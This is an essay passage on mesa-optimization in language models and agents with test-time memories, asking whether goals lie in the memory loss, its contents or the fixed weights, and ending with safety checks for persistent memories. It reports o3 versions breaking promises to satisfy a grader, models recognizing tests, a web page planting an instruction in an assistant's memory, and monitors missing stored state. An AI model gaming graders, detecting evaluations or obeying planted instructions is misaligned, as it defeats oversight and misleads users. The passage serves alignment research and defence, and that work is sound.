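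Rohin Shah objected that the evidence didn't show this. The agents' tasks were like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, where any good policy tries several machines and then stays with the best. Such a policy has to respond to what it observes, just as an agent playing Pong has to look at the ball. Shah considered this responsiveness almost no evidence that the weights contain a search algorithm. Demski then revised his essay to say that the agents provided only a small amount of evidence, though he still came to think that inner alignment problems would be common.

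Shah's objection also applies to language models with memories. If a model predicts Nora's story better after ten chapters than after one, this shows that its predictions depend on the earlier chapters, as they should. In Demski's weather example, rain becomes more likely the longer it has been raining. A fixed table of probabilities can represent this, and its forecasts of rain would improve as it was shown more rainy days, as if it were learning. We know that a test-time memory contains a learning procedure because engineers wrote one, not because the model improves during a text. Improvement alone is even weaker evidence that the memory has goals than that it learns.

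### A narrow objective can still be a bad proxy

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the memory loss is a mesa-objective, because objectives don't have to concern the outside world. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its own vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot cleans well. After training, it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Its objective concerns the contents of a container inside the robot, much as the memory loss concerns the contents of the memory, but it still leads to bad behavior.

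Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favor such narrow objectives. Working out what serves the base objective takes computation, and training can reduce this work by selecting a simpler quantity that usually correlates with that objective. People, for example, avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, without calculating the effect on their chances of having children. The learned keys and values save computation in a similar way. Outer training determines which associations tend to help prediction, so the memory only has to fit them.

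The memory loss can then fail as any proxy can. Suppose a web page states two hundred times that Nora's bicycle is at the station, then ends by saying that everything above was a joke. A memory may fit the repeated statement very well and return "station" when the correct answer is "library". It still fits pairs well on this unusual page, but the fit is no longer useful. In this sense the contrary view is right, and a designer who looks only for memories with plans would miss this failure.

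But the robot's actions, unlike the memory's updates, depend on their expected effect on its objective. It leaves the floor for the plant because the plant offers more dust. If the memory had an equally good opportunity to lower its loss, such as a chance to make the model write the same sentence over and over, that opportunity would not change its next update. A better procedure for fitting the memory might store the false statement about the station more firmly, but it would not lead the memory to seek out or produce more statements like it.

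## Could a goal lie in the network that reads and writes the memory?

A model can pursue a goal even if its memory doesn't. The goal would then lie in the outer network, which has many chances to act on it because it controls every step between an incoming token and the memory's effect on the output.

### What the outer network controls

The outer network produces the keys, values and queries, and it sets how strongly each token changes the memory. Later layers determine how the model uses the memory's output, if at all.

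The last step is easiest to see in Titan-Llama, the already trained Llama model to which Pan and Behrouz added memories. Each altered layer computes attention over the recent text and also reads the memory. For each entry of the output vector, it combines the two results as

λ × (memory's answer) + (1 − λ) × (attention's output)

A small learned gate computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the query. If the memory returns 10 and attention returns 2, the layer outputs 8 when λ is 0.75 and 2 when λ is 0. The memory loss is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the model used what it had stored.

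Outer training sets all these controls according to the base objective. Pan and Behrouz first tried to make the memory reproduce what attention over the older text would have returned. This was hard to scale and didn't work well, so they trained the added parts on next-token prediction instead. Outer training therefore favors any memory output that helps the model predict the next token, whether or not it resembles what attention would have returned.

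### Three places to look

Suppose an assistant keeps its memory after release. It reads a web page with an instruction to recommend the bicycle shop at the station to anyone who asks about repairs. A week later, Nora asks where to get a brake fixed, and the assistant recommends that shop. The goal behind this answer could lie in three places.

1. **The memory loss.** The model repeats the stored recommendation because familiar text keeps the loss low.
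2. **The memory's contents.** The memory holds something that the network reads as an instruction, and the model follows it.
3. **The outer network's fixed weights.** Outer training produced a general aim, such as winning approval, and the stored sentence only tells the model how to achieve it here.

The memory loss is the least likely place for a goal, because the memory's updates don't take into account opportunities to lower the loss later. It is harder to decide between the memory's contents and the network's fixed weights, because the contents do nothing until a network reads them, much as a program does nothing until a computer runs it. If outer training had taught the network to ignore instructions on web pages, the same contents would have no effect on Nora's answer.

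Hubinger and colleagues treat the whole network as the mesa-optimizer, so there is no need to decide which part has the goal. It is more practical to ask which part an engineer would have to change to make the model pursue something else, and whether that change would survive the next memory reset.

Their argument about stored state also concerns the whole network. In a toy calculation, they suppose that training has P bits of optimization power to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a model that can do x bits of optimization by itself on each task. It divides the rest among N tasks that each need a different policy. Each task then receives a total of

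(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. If every bit of the model's own optimization costs c bits of training, raising x by 1 costs each task c/N and gains it 1. Building an optimizer therefore pays when there are more than c different tasks. The limit on x is the computation available to the model when it runs. Stored state raises this limit, since the model can save partial results.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation rests on many questionable assumptions. It also applies to any stored state, including the keys and values in ordinary attention. If the calculation is right, a test-time memory makes the model around it more likely to search. They expected a stronger effect from networks that keep their state from one episode to the next, but in 2019 they called such networks "completely hypothetical".

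### Plans in the state, aims in the weights

Sokoban-playing networks are a good place to look for the division because researchers have edited both their changing state and their fixed weights. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent agent that learned from rewards to push four boxes onto four targets. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times per move.

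The researchers trained linear probes on these numbers to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Across the whole board, the probes' predictions form a plan, with connected paths from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for its first five moves, the plan became more accurate with each update. In examples from individual levels, the agent also dropped routes that turned out to be blocked and sometimes switched a box to a different target.

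Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on this plan by editing it. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never step here" to the state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In levels where a box had to take the longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

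An edit counted as a success only if the agent also solved the level. The successful edits therefore changed how the boxes reached their targets, but the agent still pushed boxes to targets. This suggests that the plan is in the changing state and the overall aim is somewhere else. Intermediate aims, such as which box should go to which target, seem to be in the state too, since the agent revises them as it plans.

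Taufeeque and colleagues found a likely place for the overall aim in a network of the same design. Its fixed weights contain the rules that start and extend paths, along with a preference that differs slightly from the reward. Training deducted 0.1 points per move, but the stored paths don't record their length. The agent prefers short paths because they connect first. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

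Taufeeque and colleagues say these results show that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and they contrast their network with transformers that fit a regression in context, which they don't consider agentic. The Sokoban network's state follows learned update rules and, unlike a test-time memory, has no loss of its own, so these experiments can't show whether a memory loss could become a goal. They do show that a network can keep its plans in changing state while the rules that start and extend those plans stay fixed.

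### An agent with a test-time memory

A closer match is *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), which puts TTT layers into a reinforcement learning agent. The agent gets several attempts, called episodes, at the same task and has to work out from experience what the task is. At each step, the memory receives the agent's situation, last action and last reward. The memory's weights reset every episode, but the agent keeps a summary vector from each episode and can consult it in later ones. Outer training rewards the agent for success and sets all the other weights, including those in the part that chooses actions.

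The researchers tested the agent with the memory's updates turned off. In a maze where the only reward is at a hidden location, its success fell sharply. On ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks, its success hardly changed, because the agent can see the coordinates of the goal and only has to recognize which kind of task it faces. On a third task, where the arm had to push an object to a hidden spot, the agent without updates did much worse from the first episode. It improved as summaries accumulated, but after 25 episodes it was still behind the agent with updates.

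The memory therefore matters most when the agent has to discover where the reward is. One could say that the memory's contents hold the agent's goal, since they determine which spot the arm moves toward, or equally that the fixed weights make the agent seek reward and the contents supply the reward's location. Moving the reward during an episode would help decide between these descriptions. If the agent updated its memory and changed course, the stored location would be information that serves a more general aim. Najar and colleagues keep the task fixed throughout each trial and leave changing tasks to future work.

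Their maze results also give weak evidence that the agent does not aim for a low memory loss. An agent with that aim should prefer familiar corridors, where new keys and values resemble stored ones. This agent instead visited 44.7% of the maze, compared with 25.0% and 33.0% for two transformer-based agents, and it repeated its earlier paths less. The evidence is weak because outer training rewarded the agent for finding the hidden location, and this reward could outweigh a small preference for familiar places.

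In Titan-Llama, by contrast, the frozen backbone finished training before the memory was added, so the memory loss can't have caused any tendency the backbone has to follow instructions or pursue a goal. New tendencies could still come from the added weights, which make up about 1% of the model, or from whatever the memory stores from a text.

A stored instruction can influence the model only if the model can still retrieve it. With texts of 32,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, Titan-Llama found a single hidden item 78.7% of the time. When it had to find several items at once, it succeeded only 34.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the original model. Pan and Behrouz compared the model's performance with and without memory, but not its preferences, so their results don't show whether adding memory changes a model's aims.

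### Reward-seeking without a test-time memory

A model can also acquire something like a goal in its ordinary weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In such a run, an automated program called a grader scores the model's outputs to supply the reward. The paper examines how far the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

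Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Stating both preferences matters because a model that read only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

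A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version also sided with the grader on coding style more than the early one did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little.

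These versions of o3 had no test-time memory, so the growing tendency to follow the grader must lie in their ordinary weights. The experiment also separates this tendency from the belief that directs it. The two late copies started from the same weights and differed only in what they had learned from the documents, but one usually broke its promise and the other rarely did. In a model with a persistent memory, the belief could be stored in the memory and the tendency in the fixed weights.

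The comparison is inexact because the researchers taught the beliefs by training the weights. They avoided putting the claims in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. A memory gets its contents from text the model reads, so the model might doubt a false claim there too. The 78-point gap therefore doesn't show how large an effect a web page could have through a memory.

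### Four ways to tell the places apart

If a goal is in the memory's contents, it should move with them. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this with Mamba, a recurrent language model. They gave it examples of simple tasks, such as translating English words into French or naming the capitals of countries, and saved the recurrent state that each set of examples produced. A state from only two new examples was usually enough to find a saved state for the same task. When they averaged the two states and started the model from that average, it did the task better than with the new examples alone.

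They also averaged a state from counting in English with a state from translating into French. With a suitable weighting of the two, the model continued the count in French with "quinze" (fifteen). This is a single result that wasn't tested systematically, but it suggests that the state holds the task as well as facts. Even so, a task such as "translate the next word" isn't a goal in the strict sense, because the model may carry it out without choosing its outputs for their effects.

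Researchers have also retrained the outer network while keeping the memory's update rule. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), models with LaCT and delta-rule memories get extra questions during a later stage of training, and training on the answers teaches the outer network to form more useful memories. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) changes the base objective from predicting single tokens to predicting longer sequences. In a DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, this brought the memory after the model's own response closer to the memory after the correct response than ordinary fine-tuning did. Changing the base objective thus changed what ended up in the memory, although the update rule stayed the same.

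The table shows what should happen to a model's goal under four interventions, depending on where the goal lies. The last column lists experiments that are the same as or similar to each intervention.

| Intervention | Goal in the memory loss | Goal in the contents | Goal in the fixed weights | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the memory | Returns as soon as writing resumes | Disappears until a text restores it | Stays, but the model loses stored facts | Yes, on a Sokoban network's plans (Taufeeque and colleagues) |
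| Freeze writing | Stops having any effect | Stays, and new texts can't replace it | Stays, but the model misses new facts | Yes, on language models (Hu) and a reinforcement learning agent (Najar and colleagues) |
| Swap memories between two contexts | Is the same in both contexts | Moves with the memory | Stays, but the model acts on the wrong facts | Partly, by reusing and averaging Mamba states (Pióro and colleagues) |
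| Retrain the reader on a new base objective | Stays, because the loss is unchanged | Returns with the same text, if the new reader still understands it | Changes with the new objective | Yes, with the update rule unchanged (*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*; *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*) |

Most of these experiments measured performance, and a drop in performance doesn't show what the model was aiming at. Perplexity rose when Hu froze the memory, but that could happen whether the model had lost facts or a goal.

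Højmark and colleagues' method for testing beliefs could fill the gap. One copy of a model with a memory would read that its grader rewards honesty, and another copy would read the opposite. A researcher would remove both texts so that the copies couldn't attend to them, swap the memories, and count broken promises. If the rate of broken promises followed the swapped memories, the belief would be in the memory's contents. Repeating the test with early and late versions of the model would show how much the effect depends on the fixed weights.

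Clearing a memory returns it to its starting weights, which were learned in outer training. A tendency stored in those weights would survive every reset, so it would look like one stored in the network's fixed weights. In end-to-end designs, the starting weights and the fixed weights overlap even more.

### Safety checks for a memory that persists

Developers usually test a model before release and assume that the released model is the one they tested. If the memory persists, only the fixed weights are sure to be the same. If evaluators had tested only the copy of the late version of o3 that believed its grader rewarded honesty, they would have seen it break its promise 9% of the time. If a memory later replaced that belief with its opposite, the rate might rise sharply without any change to the fixed weights.

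Evaluators should therefore test a model with many different memories, including ones left by hostile web pages and by long periods of ordinary use. Testing only with an empty memory could also let the model detect the test. If the memory is nearly always full after release, the model might learn that an empty one means it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found cases where models recognized a test from a different clue, a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's, and chose their answer accordingly.

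A low memory loss is not evidence that the contents are safe, since the memory can fit a harmful instruction perfectly. Developers would need to read the contents, and some evidence suggests that this can work. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compares two ways of recovering the intermediate results of calculations in four Mamba models. One reads the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next, and the other reads the recurrent state. The best way of reading the state did better than reading the residual stream on four to six of six groups of tasks, depending on the model. A monitor that reads only the residual stream may therefore miss something that the model has stored. But finding an intermediate result is much easier than recognizing a goal, and a reading method that works on Mamba may not work on a deep memory like the one in Titans.

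*RADE* (2026), a framework for deployed language models, recommends keeping recent facts and user preferences outside the model, where an operator can correct or delete each item without retraining. Deleting a harmful item from a test-time memory is harder because the memory mixes its items together. Suppose a one-number memory starts at zero, uses the delta rule with a step size of ½, and receives 4 and then 10 with the same unit key. It goes from 0 to 2 and then to 6. To remove a harmful 4, an operator might subtract the 2 it added, leaving 4. But a memory that had received only the 10 would contain 5. The subtraction fails because the size of the second write depended on the value already stored.

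In a purely additive memory, subtracting the harmful pair restores the correct number, as long as the operator has kept a record of the pair. But this doesn't repair the whole model. While the harmful pair was in the memory, it affected the layer's output, which the layers above turned into keys and values for their own memories. To remove every trace, the operator would have to restore all the memories from a copy made before the harmful text, then run the later texts again. This requires regular copies of the memories and a record of everything the model has read.

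The same copies would help explain an incident. If a released assistant starts recommending one shop to everyone, engineers can load its memory into a fresh copy of the model and give the released assistant an older memory. If the fresh copy then recommends the shop and the released assistant stops, restoring an older memory is enough for now. Another web page could still cause the same problem, because the fixed weights that made the model follow such an instruction haven't changed. If the released assistant keeps recommending the shop and the fresh copy doesn't, engineers should check whether the released assistant's fixed weights match the ones they tested.

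Developers can also limit who can write to the memory. This matters most for systems that learn from outside material after release. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) mentions WAM-TTT, a robot system whose memory updates on unlabeled videos of people during deployment. Anyone who can choose the videos can influence what the robot stores, and perhaps what it does next. A video filter would be easier to inspect than the memory's weights, but it would have to detect harmful videos before the robot learned from them.
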